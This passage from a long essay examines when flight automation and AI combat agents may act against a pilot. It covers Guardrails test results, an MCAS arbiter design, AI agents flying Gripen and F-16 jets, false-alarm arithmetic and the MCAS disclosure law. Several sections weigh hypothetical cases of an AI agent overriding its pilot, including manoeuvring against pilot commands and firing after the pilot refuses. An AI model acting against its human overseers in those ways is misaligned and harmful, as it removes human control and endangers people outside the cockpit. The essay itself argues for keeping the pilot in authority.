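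The load-factor limit did not use the blend. The computer cut the command off at 4 g, the same reference clipping that Autenrieb describes. The designers had modelled the aircraft's response as a simple lag, which approaches the commanded value and never passes it. The real F-16 responded in a more complicated way and briefly exceeded the limit. The overshoots were small, and a wider safety margin or a better model would fix them, but they show that a guarantee about the model did not hold exactly for the aircraft.

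One of the team's aims in the altitude test was for the pilot to always keep some control. The test met this aim, since λ stayed below 1 throughout. When the pilot pitched down from the ceiling, about 100 seconds into the test, λ quickly fell to zero and the pilot regained full control.

At the vertical boundary the pilot had much less influence. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside the boundary, and for about 25 seconds the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side. λ stayed close to 1 throughout, so the stick had almost no effect on the roll. In practice, the limit was hard for as long as the pilot pushed against it.

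The two tests differ less than they may seem to, because the pilot did not get through the altitude floor either. In the worked example, the pilot still has a third of the control when the aircraft stops rolling towards the boundary. Having a share of the command changes how the aircraft feels and how close it gets to the limit, but does not let the pilot cross it.

The combined tests show how limits can conflict. In one, Guardrails gradually banked the jet to 75° to keep it inside the boundary. A level turn at that angle needs 3.86 g, which leaves almost none of the 4 g allowance for a climb if the jet is also near the altitude floor. Later in that test, the pilot pulled hard to get away from the floor, and the computer let the aircraft pull up but capped the command at 4 g. In a different test, the pilot ended the run by overriding Guardrails and taking back control.

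### The oscillation the designers left in

When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. As it neared the limit, λ rose and the backup command pushed it away. As the margin grew, λ fell and the pilot's push took effect again. The load factor also lags behind the command, which probably helped keep the cycle going.

Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the motion by making λ rise more steeply near the limit, so that the backup manoeuvre took over almost completely, or by using a more forceful backup manoeuvre. They did neither, because they gave high priority to the pilot keeping adequate control near the limit.

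That is a reasonable choice for a research aircraft at 18,700 feet, where a few feet of bobbing does no harm. It would be harder to defend near the ground. Auto GCAS's designers faced a similar choice and chose the opposite, locking the pilot out of roll and yaw. How much sharing is acceptable depends on what happens if the aircraft passes the limit.

Guardrails also began to intervene higher above the altitude floor than it needed to. Auto GCAS's developers would have treated this as a nuisance problem, although a gentle early correction is less annoying than a 5 g pull. A steeper λ would delay the intervention but leave the pilot less control close to the limit.

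### What the guarantee assumes

The proof behind Guardrails shows that if the aircraft starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre is safe, it stays in such states whatever the pilot commands. But the proof covers a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that such guarantees are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

The model treats the aircraft as a single point with an angle of attack of zero. It ignores wind, and it ignores changes in airspeed because Guardrails did not control the throttle. These simplifications are common in control design, and the flight results suggest they were good enough for the limits tested. Because of them, however, the version flown in 2024 did not protect against a stall. The X-62A lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

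A steady 50-knot wind blowing towards a boundary would carry a jet flying alongside it about 2,100 feet closer in 25 seconds. The model does not predict that drift, but the computer would detect the change in position and correct for it. It could not correct for an error in the position reading itself in this way.

The paper reports no test with false sensor data. The formula uses h without checking it, so an error in the margin gives either the pilot or the computer too much control. If the altitude reading is 500 feet too high, the pilot can descend to 500 feet below the floor before the computer takes over completely. If the reading is 500 feet too low, the computer starts intervening 500 feet early.

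A large error is worse because it can bypass the gradual blend and give the computer full control at once. In the worked example, the computer should have 8% of the control when the aircraft is five seconds from the boundary. If a bad reading puts the margin at zero, the computer's share is 100% until the reading clears or the pilot disengages the system.

Fourteen successes are also a small sample. If they were independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% with 95% confidence. Auto GCAS had made 1,670 automatic recoveries by the time it entered service. The pilot was also deliberately wrong in every Guardrails test, so the flights show that the blend can stop a pilot who is about to cross a limit, but not what happens when the pilot is right and the computer is wrong. The designers also intend Guardrails to supervise AI pilots, but a human flew all of these tests.

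### Checking the evidence before choosing

Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, start from the case that the Guardrails tests left out. They argue that any fixed rule about whether the pilot or the computer prevails is a weak point. The original MCAS relied too much on the computer, and in their view the redesigned one relies too much on the pilot, who may be mistaken. They propose a version of MCAS in which software called an arbiter first decides which sensor data to use.

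The arbiter needs an opinion on the angle of attack that does not come from the vanes. It gets one by calculating the angle in two other ways. One method uses the components of the aircraft's velocity through the air. The other works backwards through the lift equation, from the lift that the wing must be producing to the angle that would produce it. Then it makes two checks:

1. It keeps the calculated angle only if the two methods agree within a small tolerance.
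2. It keeps a vane's reading only if that reading is close to the calculated angle.

MCAS may act only if the data that pass the checks indicate a stall or an approaching one. If no data pass, MCAS stays off. If the data pass and the angle of attack remains high, MCAS may trim the nose down more than once, as the original version did.

The example below uses invented figures. The aircraft's true angle of attack is 3° in the first two rows and 18° in the third.

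| Situation | Left vane | Right vane | Calculated angle | Redesigned MCAS | With the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vane 21° too high | 24° | 3° | 3.5° | Off, because the vanes disagree | Keeps the right vane and does not trim |
| Both vanes wrong together | 20° | 21° | 3.5° | Trims, because the vanes agree | Rejects both vanes and does not trim |
| Real approach to a stall | 18° | 18.5° | 17.5° | Trims once | Trims, and can repeat |

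The second row is the strongest argument for the arbiter, because a calculation from different data can expose a fault that both vanes share. But the lift method needs airspeed, and on the 737 MAX a false vane reading also corrupts the speed display. If the bad speed affected only one of the two methods, their results would disagree and MCAS would stay off, which is safe enough. But if it shifted both results by the same amount, they would pass the first check.

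The arbiter's decision depends only on how good the evidence of a stall is, not on the pilot's command. When that evidence is good, the computer takes priority, even if the pilot has a sound reason to hold the nose up, such as rising ground ahead.

### What the simulations found

Curran and colleagues tested three versions of MCAS in an open-source flight simulator with a scripted pilot. In some runs they fed MCAS false angle-of-attack readings, and in others the pilot pitched up into a stall.

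| Test | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | With the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vane jumps to a false angle | Unrecoverable from 17° | No failure | No failure |
| One vane reads too high by a fixed amount | Unrecoverable from 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
| One vane reads 18° too high for 50 seconds | Recoverable if the pilot reacts within 2.8 s | No failure | No failure |
| Pilot pitches up into a stall and reacts after 5 s | Recoverable up to 51.5° nose-up | Up to 46.3° | Up to 51.5° |
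| Pilot stalls at 50° nose-up | Recoverable if the pilot reacts within 5.6 s | Within 3.9 s | Within 5.6 s |

Neither the arbiter nor Boeing's redesign failed in the sensor-fault tests. The paper claims that the arbiter also handles two false vanes at once, which would be its main advantage over the redesign. This follows from the arbiter's logic, but the simulations did not show it because the stress tests corrupted only one vane.

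In the test, the arbiter gave the pilot 1.7 more seconds to react in a stall because it let MCAS trim repeatedly, which also made the original MCAS so dangerous when its data were false. The test manoeuvre was extreme for an airliner, about 20° beyond Airbus's normal pitch limit. The redesign was also tested on recovering a stalled aircraft, which was never MCAS's purpose.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison between versions, because the simulated aircraft was probably harder to save than the real one. The simulated pilot had to react to the original MCAS within 2.8 seconds, but all three real crews let the first nose-down movement run for much longer without losing the aircraft at that point.

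Part of the reason may be the scripted pilot, which pulled the column slightly, turned the trim wheel at a constant speed, and never used the cutout switches that saved flight 043. The paper wrongly states that the original design had no such switch. The constant cranking speed also doesn't account for the wheel becoming too heavy to turn, as it did on Ethiopian 302. Curran and colleagues had no access to Boeing's software, so they rebuilt both versions of MCAS from public sources. Their replay of Lion Air 610 closely followed the real flight path, but it assumed a vane error of 15°, while the investigators found 21°.

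The paper suggests letting pilots switch off the arbiter's version of MCAS, so that pilots and regulators will trust the system. It acknowledges that this puts the pilot back in charge as a last resort, which is the kind of fixed rule the proposal is meant to replace.

### Fixed priority, blending and arbitration

| Rule | If the pilot is wrong | If the data are wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
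| Computer always prevails | The limit holds | The pilot must find a way round the limit | Airbus normal law |
| Pilot always prevails | The mistake goes through, against resistance | The pilot can push through | Boeing 777 |
| Blending | The limit holds, after a gradual approach | The limit moves by the size of the error | Guardrails |
| Arbitration | The computer acts if the data pass the checks | The computer stays out if the checks catch the error | Curran and colleagues' MCAS |

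Fixed priority is simpler for pilots than either newer method, because they can learn it from a one-sentence explanation. With blending, the same stick movement has different effects at different distances from a limit. When the computer's share is only 5% or 10%, the pilot may not notice that it is involved. With arbitration, the outcome depends on calculations the pilot cannot see. Both newer methods therefore make the computer harder to anticipate, and test pilots valued being able to anticipate Auto GCAS.

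A designer can use both blending and arbitration because they solve different problems. A system could first use arbitration to decide whether the margin is reliable, then use blending to set how much control the computer should have at that margin.

Suppose the check on the computer's position data fails while a pilot is holding the stick over towards a boundary and the two commands are cancelling each other. If the computer's share drops straight to zero, the pilot's full 40° per second takes effect at once, towards the boundary. Air France 447 lost its protection just as abruptly. The computer's share would have to fade out over a few seconds, with a warning, and the designer would have to decide how long to keep acting on data that has failed the check.

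## When a combat AI assistant may act against the pilot's inputs

Auto GCAS and Guardrails each protect a few fixed limits. An AI agent that can fly a whole air battle could conflict with its pilot over almost anything the aircraft does. Since 2025, three test programmes have put such agents in control of Gripen and F-16 fighters with a pilot on board. Where the developers have published how control is transferred, the pilot gives it to the agent and can take it back.

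### Agents that the pilot switches on

Centaur, an AI agent from the German defence company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which it improved by trial and error in simulated fights against itself. The flights rehearsed combat beyond visual range, where aircraft find each other by radar and fight with long-range missiles. According to Helsing (2025), Centaur had full control of the manoeuvring once the pilot switched it on, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time. The Gripen E has one seat, so these were the same person.

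Centaur did not fire but "cued the pilot to fire", according to Saab (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the missiles were simulated. The test team seems to have chosen to leave firing to the pilot, rather than being limited by the software. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) lists target engagement and missile delivery among Centaur's outputs, along with navigation and manoeuvring.

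The US programme, VENOM, modifies F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced on 16 July 2026 that an agent was flying one of these jets (DARPA, 2026). The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control and otherwise supervises, an arrangement engineers call "human on the loop".

In November 2026 Saab revealed its own AI agents. Singsit (2026) reports in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* that one flew a Gripen E autonomously. Dagens PS's *Saab* reports that the agents can support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside, but it does not describe how the pilot hands over control or takes it back. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months,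 so the handover procedure will soon matter outside flight tests.

None of these accounts describes an agent that can seize control. The designs also separate the agent from flight-critical software. DARPA's kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, and Felstead writes that the Gripen E's software updates stay completely separate from its flight control system. So the aircraft's own load and angle-of-attack limits probably apply to the agent's commands as well as the pilot's.

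Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that the pilot "is still the commander of the aircraft, and will continue to be". He was speaking about the Gripen. For Europe's next fighters, countries that have not settled who will build an aircraft can't yet have a binding rule on when its software may overrule the pilot. Sweden aims to choose its next combat aircraft by 2031, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. Janes reports that Saab intends to fly uncrewed demonstrators before 2030 and has a concept for an aircraft that could follow in the mid-2030s. Germany, a partner with France and Spain in the Future Combat Air System, is assessing other routes to a sixth-generation fighter. Shephard Media reports that these include talks with Sweden and with the partners in GCAP, the programme of Britain, Italy and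 Japan.

### Why a switch may not be enough

Segertoft argues for the agent because it frees the pilot's attention for other work, but this also makes the pilot slower to notice when the agent has gone wrong.

According to McDaniel's *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a 1988 paper from a US Air Force laboratory, a pilot who continuously watches an automatic function can intervene in about one second. A pilot attending to something else needs several seconds to notice the fault, work out what has failed and decide what to do. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 760 feet in one second and 3,800 feet in five. McDaniel concludes that if the automation of a critical task is unreliable, the pilot must keep watching it and so gains no free attention.

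He proposed 16 rules for fighter cockpits. Several bear directly on who prevails:

- The pilot must be able to override, disable or disconnect any automatic function, and a single action must be enough if the function is critical.
- The computer may not decide to fire weapons. At a minimum, the pilot must give informed consent.
- Before a function takes over from an incapacitated pilot, it must query the pilot and get no response.
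- After the pilot overrides a function, it must hold a safe or neutral state until the pilot's first control input.

McDaniel starts from the legal rule that the pilot in command is the final authority over the aircraft. On this view, automation is authority that the pilot has lent to a machine and can withdraw at will, which explains why his rules leave so little room for a computer that opposes the pilot. But he also concludes that if a pilot would need too long to recover from a system failure, the system must put the aircraft into a safe state by itself. Arguably, the system could also do this when the pilot fails.

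In 2012, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people and automation share work, used probability theory to argue that a machine can be justified in taking authority without the human's consent, which they call machine-initiated trading of authority. Such an argument depends on how likely it is that the pilot actually needs help when the machine detects a problem, and that likelihood can be surprisingly low.

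### Ten false alarms for each rescue

Suppose a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours, which is close to the rate of confirmed Auto GCAS saves. Suppose also that the computer catches 99% of these cases and triggers falsely once in 10,000 hours.

In a million hours, the computer makes 9.9 correct interventions and 100 false ones. Only 9.9 out of 109.9, about 9%, are warranted. In general:

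warranted share = s × r / (s × r + f)

Here r is the rate of real need, s is the share of real needs that the computer detects, and f is the rate of false triggers. Because real need is rare, the warranted share depends mostly on f. Raising s from 99% to 99.9% increases the warranted share only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting false triggers to one per 100,000 hours increases it to about 50%.

A function can still be worth having if 91% of its interventions are unnecessary, because an unnecessary intervention may cost little. Let q be the share of caught cases in which the pilot would have lost the aircraft without help, and k the chance that a false intervention destroys it. The function saves more aircraft than it loses if

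k < q × s × r / f

With the rates above, the right-hand side is about 0.1 × q. If the pilot would always have crashed without the function, it is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 10% of false interventions are fatal. If an alert pilot would have escaped 70% of the time, the limit drops to about 3%.

The table applies this to a million flight hours. The values of q and k are invented, except for k in the last row, which comes from the 737 MAX, where two of the three known false activations of MCAS ended in a crash. That value overstates the danger if other crews handled false activations that nobody investigated.

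| Intervention | q | k | Aircraft saved | Aircraft lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground recovery, pilot unconscious | 100% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 0.1 | +9.8 |
| Missile evasion, pilot alert | 30% | 2% | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Missile evasion in close formation, pilot alert | 30% | 5% | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| A function as dangerous when false as the original MCAS | 100% | 67% | 9.9 | 67 | −57 |

The computer is equally accurate in all four rows, so whether it should intervene depends only on the consequences. For missile evasion, a small change in k reverses the answer.

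Letting the pilot cancel an intervention changes the calculation, because the pilot's response is evidence of whether the intervention is needed. Suppose the computer warns the pilot one second before it acts. Suppose also that 95% of pilots who need rescuing do nothing, because they are unconscious or disoriented, and that 90% of pilots facing a false alarm cancel it. About 19 interventions then go ahead per million hours, and nearly half of them are warranted. Pilots cancel about 90, and only about one cancellation in 180 is a mistake, so a computer that ignored these cancellations would almost always be wrong to do so. The benefit disappears if pilots need ten seconds to understand the alarm, as the MAX crews did.

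War changes the rates of both real threats and false triggers. If real missile threats occur once in 100 hours and false triggers stay at once in 10,000, then 99% of evasive manoeuvres are warranted. But an enemy who uses decoys and jamming could raise the false rate to once in 10 hours, which brings the share back to 9%. A rule that test crews tuned in peacetime may therefore be wrong in a war, and nobody can say in advance whether it will intervene too readily or too reluctantly.

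### An unconscious pilot

The case for overruling the pilot is strongest when the pilot is unconscious, because a hand slumped against the stick still produces a command that the pilot didn't choose.

The computer has to detect that the pilot is unconscious, which is difficult. A pilot who has not touched the controls for 18 seconds may have had no reason to, like the crew of the A340 over the Atlantic. Auto GCAS avoids the problem because it acts on the aircraft's predicted path and needs no information about the pilot's state.

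Even in a dive, the computer can follow McDaniel's rule that it must first query the pilot, provided it asks early enough. In a 60° dive at 450 knots, the aircraft loses nearly 2,000 feet during a three-second query, so if the recovery has to start at 2,900 feet, the query can start at 4,900. The closing chevrons on the F-16's display already work roughly this way, since a pilot who sees them and pulls up has answered the query.

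Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path, which does little to help a pilot who is still unconscious with an enemy nearby. A combat agent such as Centaur could keep flying. McDaniel's query fits well because there is more time by then. The agent would ask the pilot, wait several seconds, ask again, then turn for home. However, the pilot could wake to find the aircraft somewhere unexpected, under the control of software that may have misjudged the threat. It would be reasonable to let the agent climb, turn away and navigate, but not attack, because an unconscious pilot cannot consent to an attack.

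### A command beyond the airframe's limits

Fighters already block commands that would exceed their load limit, so pilots stopped objecting to this kind of override long before anyone proposed an AI assistant. The limit is known in advance, the aircraft measures its load directly, and a mistaken intervention usually only makes the turn slightly weaker.

An AI assistant should leave flight-envelope limits where the engineers set them. Pilots sometimes need to exceed a firm limit, which is why the F/A-18 and the F-16 have overrides, but that is not a reason to give the assistant authority over the limit. If the assistant could tighten it, for example because it predicted that the pilot would need the airframe's remaining strength later, the pilot would face a limit that moved for reasons no display could explain in time.

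The agent's own commands need a lower g limit than the pilot's. A pilot who pulls 8 g knows when the load will come and tenses beforehand, but one who is reading a display when the agent pulls 8 g is unprepared and may black out. Auto GCAS, which may act on an unprepared pilot, pulls only 5 g. The agent's limit could reasonably rise once the pilot confirms being ready.

### A missile-evasion manoeuvre

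The best argument for letting the agent act first is how much turn the aircraft loses if the pilot reacts late. A missile 30,000 feet away, closing at 3,000 feet per second, arrives in ten seconds. An aircraft in a level 5 g turn at 450 knots changes heading by about 12° per second. If the pilot is busy and starts the turn four seconds later than the agent would have, the aircraft loses nearly 50° of turn.

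An AI assistant has much worse evidence of an incoming missile than of an impending ground collision. Terrain is fixed and mapped, but a missile warning depends on sensors that the enemy is trying to fool. If an enemy learned which signal made an aircraft break off its attack, transmitting that signal would be cheaper than firing a missile. Even when the warning is correct, turning away from one missile may expose the aircraft to another or end the radar contact that is guiding the pilot's own missile. A pilot might also accept a higher risk to protect a wingman, and the assistant can take that into account only if someone has specified how much weight to give the wingman's safety.

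Skill in simulated fights doesn't settle whether a combat AI may overrule its pilot either. *AI on wings*, a slide presentation by Saab's head of advanced programmes (Nilsson, 2025), gives the result of Centaur's contest with a human pilot as "50/50…in May". In the test, one aircraft fought another inside a fixed combat area, each supported by a radar aircraft. Nilsson suggests that further training may have changed the balance, and a Saab test pilot told reporters that the number of human pilots who still have a chance will fall fast.

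Suppose the agent becomes clearly better than the pilot. Given a choice between two manoeuvres, it is right 90% of the time and the pilot 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree 26% of the time, and the agent is right in 69% of those disagreements, which still leaves the pilot right in nearly a third. If both were right half the time, as the May result might suggest, each would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed. An agent can also be better on average but worse when its sensors are being deceived, which is when a pilot is most likely to object.

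McDaniel's ten-level scale of automation includes a suitable compromise called optional consent, in which the computer announces an action, waits for a fixed time and then goes ahead unless the pilot stops it. A two-second wait loses about 24° of turn. A pilot expecting an attack could shorten the wait before the fight, and so give consent while there is still time to think. If the pilot is already manoeuvring hard in another direction, the agent should show its recommendation but leave the controls alone, because the pilot may be responding to something the agent cannot detect, and the evidence against the pilot's command is too weak to justify overriding it.

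Nilsson also asks, on the last slide, whether tactics should come from "Air Force or Industry". If a company trains an agent with a larger reward for surviving than for hitting its target, the company has decided how much risk the pilot takes.

### A forbidden boundary

A boundary can mark a border, a safety zone for civil traffic or the edge of a training range. The aircraft's position is known, the line does not move, and a small early correction is usually enough. Guardrails showed in flight that a computer can keep a pilot inside such a line even when the pilot is determined to cross it. This would help a pilot who has lost track of position in a fight, as well as the people on the other side of the line.

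However, crossing a boundary is rarely as bad as hitting the ground. A pilot may need to cross one to avoid a missile or a collision, or to reach a runway with a failing engine. Satellite navigation is also often jammed or fed false signals. An error of one nautical mile would misplace the boundary by eight seconds' flight at 450 knots, and a hard limit would then push the aircraft away from a boundary that isn't there, perhaps towards the enemy.

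The boundary should be hard for the agent and soft for the pilot. The agent should not decide that its tactics matter more than a border, but the pilot may, because the pilot can be held accountable for that decision afterwards. The Centaur trials had a predefined combat area of this kind.

A hard boundary would force an agent evading a missile near the edge to turn back towards the missile, and the pilot would need a second or more to take over and cross. The pilot could not always widen the area beforehand. Limits can also conflict, as the boundary and the altitude floor did in a Guardrails test. The designer has to rank them in advance, and avoiding the ground should come first, because a crash is irreversible and the pilot can explain an illegal crossing afterwards.

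### Weapon release

The agent and the pilot may conflict over weapons in two ways. The agent may recommend firing when the pilot refuses, or the pilot may try to fire when the agent's data indicate that the target is a friendly or civil aircraft.

If the agent could fire against the pilot's refusal, its errors would harm people outside the cockpit, who have no override. If it performed like the rescue system in the worked example, ten out of eleven releases would be at something it should not have attacked. A better agent would make fewer such errors, and a pilot who consents to each shot can also be wrong. A supporter of letting the agent fire would also say that an enemy who relies on machine speed gains a decisive second or two. But the pilot's refusal is a second check that depends partly on different evidence, and firing against it removes that check.

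McDaniel rules out such a release. US policy is less strict. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. A weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action normally needs a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems that people supervise, including those that defend crewed aircraft and ships against sudden or mass attacks by engaging objects such as missiles. A fighter could therefore carry an automatic defence against incoming missiles under lighter review than an agent that attacked another aircraft on its own. A pilot cannot meaningfully supervise either system without being able to stop it, so an agent that fired after the pilot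 refused would be very hard to reconcile with the policy.

Past accidents show that a human decision is not enough by itself. *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, examines the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The Vincennes's captain gave the order to fire. *Machine Failing* does not deny human error but argues that the way the military acquired and developed these systems set their users up to fail. A pilot who presses the trigger because a screen displays "fire" has consented, but McDaniel's rule requires informed consent, which depends on what the pilot can see and has time to check.

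Letting the agent block a shot is more defensible, because holding fire is usually reversible and a missile launch may not be. But a mistaken block could be fatal to a pilot under attack, and the enemy could try to cause one by imitating a friendly identification signal. A soft limit addresses the risks of both a mistaken shot and a mistaken block. The agent blocks the first trigger press and shows the reason, and a second, deliberate press fires the weapon. This delays the shot by perhaps a second or two, and the pilot remains responsible for it.

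### What the trigger must prove

An automatic function should act against the pilot only when waiting for the pilot would probably be too late and at least two kinds of evidence that cannot fail together indicate the danger. The second requirement would have kept the original MCAS and the protection on Lufthansa's A321 from activating falsely, and it might have saved the F-35 at Eielson.

Requiring stronger evidence before an automated function acts delays it, as happened with the A320's brakes at Warsaw. The stricter requirement is justified only when a false action is more dangerous than a late one. This is normally true for an agent that might overpower the pilot, because the pilot can still act if the agent doesn't. An unconscious pilot can't, so a ground-recovery function should act on weaker evidence than a missile-evasion function.

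It is also hard to prove that false triggers are rare. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in 10,000 hours, a test team would need about 30,000 hours without one. Simulation can supply those hours. Helsing estimates that Centaur gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. But a simulator produces only the sensor faults its engineers program into it, and nobody had foreseen the spikes that pitched Qantas flight 72 down.

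Frequent updates make test evidence out of date. Nilsson describes a new version of Centaur every week, with Saab's test results used to develop the next. That is close to what *Machine Failing* recommends, since operators can report problems while engineers can still fix them. But last week's false-trigger rate was measured on a different version of the agent. The part of the software that may overrule the pilot should therefore change much less often than the part that gives advice.

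### How much the function may do

The authority limit should keep the aircraft recoverable by the pilot, whatever the function has done. The original MCAS did not meet this requirement, because each activation added to the last until the control column became too heavy. A function that acts once, by a limited amount, and then returns control to the pilot does meet it.

If Auto GCAS could act only once in a flight, a pilot who stayed unconscious after the first recovery might hit the ground in the next dive. In Curran and colleagues' simulations, MCAS also saved more aircraft from severe stalls when it could trim repeatedly. Such a function should therefore be able to act again, but only on new evidence, as the redesigned MCAS does. For a ground-recovery function, a second dive after a completed recovery counts as new evidence, but an unchanged false reading does not.

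### How the pilot stops it

The pilot must be able to stop the function with one deliberate action, without first diagnosing the fault. The crews of Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 had ways to stop MCAS, but they needed to know too much to use them well. An F-16 pilot can use the paddle switch without knowing what went wrong.

Easy overrides are dangerous too, which is why an F-16 ignores a light push on the stick during a ground recovery. Pilots can also forget that a system has been switched to manual. McDaniel describes a B-1A bomber crash in which the crew had done this with the system that moves fuel to balance the aircraft, and the pilot forgot. When the wings swept forward, the centre of gravity was too far back, but another automatic function hid the worsening handling until it was too late. The bomber stalled and crashed, killing one of the crew.

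So an override should stop the current action and then expire, unless the pilot chooses to keep the function off. Expiry is dangerous if the function restarts on the same false evidence, as MCAS did five seconds after each press of the trim switch. The function should therefore need new evidence before it acts again. A pilot who cancels a false missile evasion would then not have to fight the same manoeuvre a few seconds later, but would still get help against a different missile.

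## How pilots must be told what the automation can do

An override switch helps pilots only if they know that a function is moving the controls. The captain of Lion Air 043 stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed, and blamed speed trim in his report. Pilots need to learn about a function before the flight, through manuals and training, and to be alerted while it acts, through what they see, hear and feel.

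### How Boeing left MCAS out of the manual

The House Transportation Committee traced the omission to 2013, when Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They chose to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, which 737 pilots already knew. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

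In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA group that sets training requirements to let Boeing remove MCAS from the crew operating manual and the training course. He argued that crews would not notice MCAS because it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA group agreed.

That was a fair description of the original design, but Boeing was enlarging MCAS that same month. The change also allowed MCAS, previously limited to high altitude, to operate at relatively low altitude and airspeed, according to the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). Later in 2016 the technical pilot saw MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague that he had unknowingly misled the regulators. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief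 technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

Boeing argued that pilots needed the runaway-stabiliser procedure, whatever the cause of the runaway. The argument has some merit, because a manual that describes everything is hard to use. The FAA's draft guidance, *Airplane Flight Manual*, recommends keeping the approved flight manual to "the smallest practicable amount of material" and putting detailed system descriptions in the separate crew operating manual. But MCAS was missing from the crew operating manual too, except in its list of abbreviations.

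*14 C.F.R. § 25.1581* also requires the approved flight manual to contain any information that the aircraft's design or handling makes necessary for safe operation. Boeing could leave MCAS out only by judging it unnecessary, and that judgement relied on the same assumption as its safety assessment, that pilots would recognise and counter the stabiliser movement without help.

Leaving out the name also made it harder for crews to pass on what they had learned. The captain of flight 043 had no term he could have used to explain to the mechanics or the next crew that the trim was connected to the faulty vane.

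### What pilots learned after Lion Air 610

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, and the FAA made the bulletin's instructions mandatory the next day. It warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, which could restart five seconds after the pilot released the switch. It did not name MCAS or explain when the system could operate, so pilots could not learn from it that extending the flaps would stop the trim.

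A second message, on 10 November, named MCAS and described the conditions in which it could operate and the size of each stabilizer movement. The union representing American Airlines pilots told its members that this was the first description they had seen.

Flight 302 crashed four months later, after its crew had used the cutout switches as instructed. Pilots can learn which switch to use from a written description, but it is a poor way to teach them how soon the trim wheel will become too heavy to turn.

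### The disclosure duty of 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* now requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA five categories of "safety critical information". The first covers any system that, "without being commanded by the flight crew", operates a safety-critical function needed to control the aircraft in flight, or otherwise changes its flight path or airspeed. Manufacturers must tell the FAA how such a system works, what it is for and how it can fail.

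| Information | Manufacturer must give it to the FAA | Must also appear in the manuals under this law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that act without a crew command | Yes | Yes, with procedures for when they fail or misbehave |
| Autopilot and automatic thrust, including how they show their modes | Yes | Only if they also belong in the first category |
| Failures expected to be hazardous or catastrophic | Yes | No |
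| Handling that meets the rules only with the help of software | Yes | No |
| Safety assessments of these systems | Yes | No |

The manuals column matters most to pilots, and it depends almost entirely on the first category. The law requires a description and a procedure, but not training or a cockpit signal when the function acts.

Manufacturers must also report later changes that would materially alter their disclosures. A knowing violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, about the discount Boeing had offered Southwest on a single aircraft. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf also loses their airline transport pilot certificate. A related provision, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*, required the FAA to make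 applicants list all new systems and planned changes in a single document at the start. Regulators should no longer have to search scattered papers to find a function like MCAS.

### How the FAA has carried it out

The FAA proposed a rule in January 2024, more than three years after the law passed. Manufacturers would send the information to the FAA rather than to their own employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf. They would have to submit it at least six months before their requested certification date or within a year of applying, whichever comes first. They would then have three business days to report any change that could affect a certification assumption, which would clearly have included Boeing's enlargement of MCAS in 2016.

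The FAA appears not to have finished the rule, and has used temporary notices in the meantime. *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (FAA, 2026), issued on 24 March 2026, is the third under that title. The first (FAA, 2023) expired in November 2024, and the second (FAA, 2025) was not issued until March 2025. The FAA's draft of the first notice states that it does not have the force of law. The draft quotes the paragraphs about disclosure to the agency but omits the one about manuals, and the outline of the 2024 proposal has no section on manuals either. The law still requires the FAA to make sure the manuals are complete, but neither document explains how the agency will do so.

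A manufacturer that underrates a function's hazard could also argue that the function does not belong in the manual. The FAA explains that the first category would include envelope protection, automatic trim and similar systems whose failure or false activation would be rated hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation as "major", one level lower. The law is broader, since it covers anything that changes the flight path, and the FAA's list is not meant to be complete.

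The FAA gives MCAS as an example of the fourth category, software that makes an aircraft's handling comply with the rules. The 2020 law would therefore have required Boeing to disclose MCAS to the FAA whatever its hazard rating, but it is less certain that pilots would have read about it.

### The load reduction device

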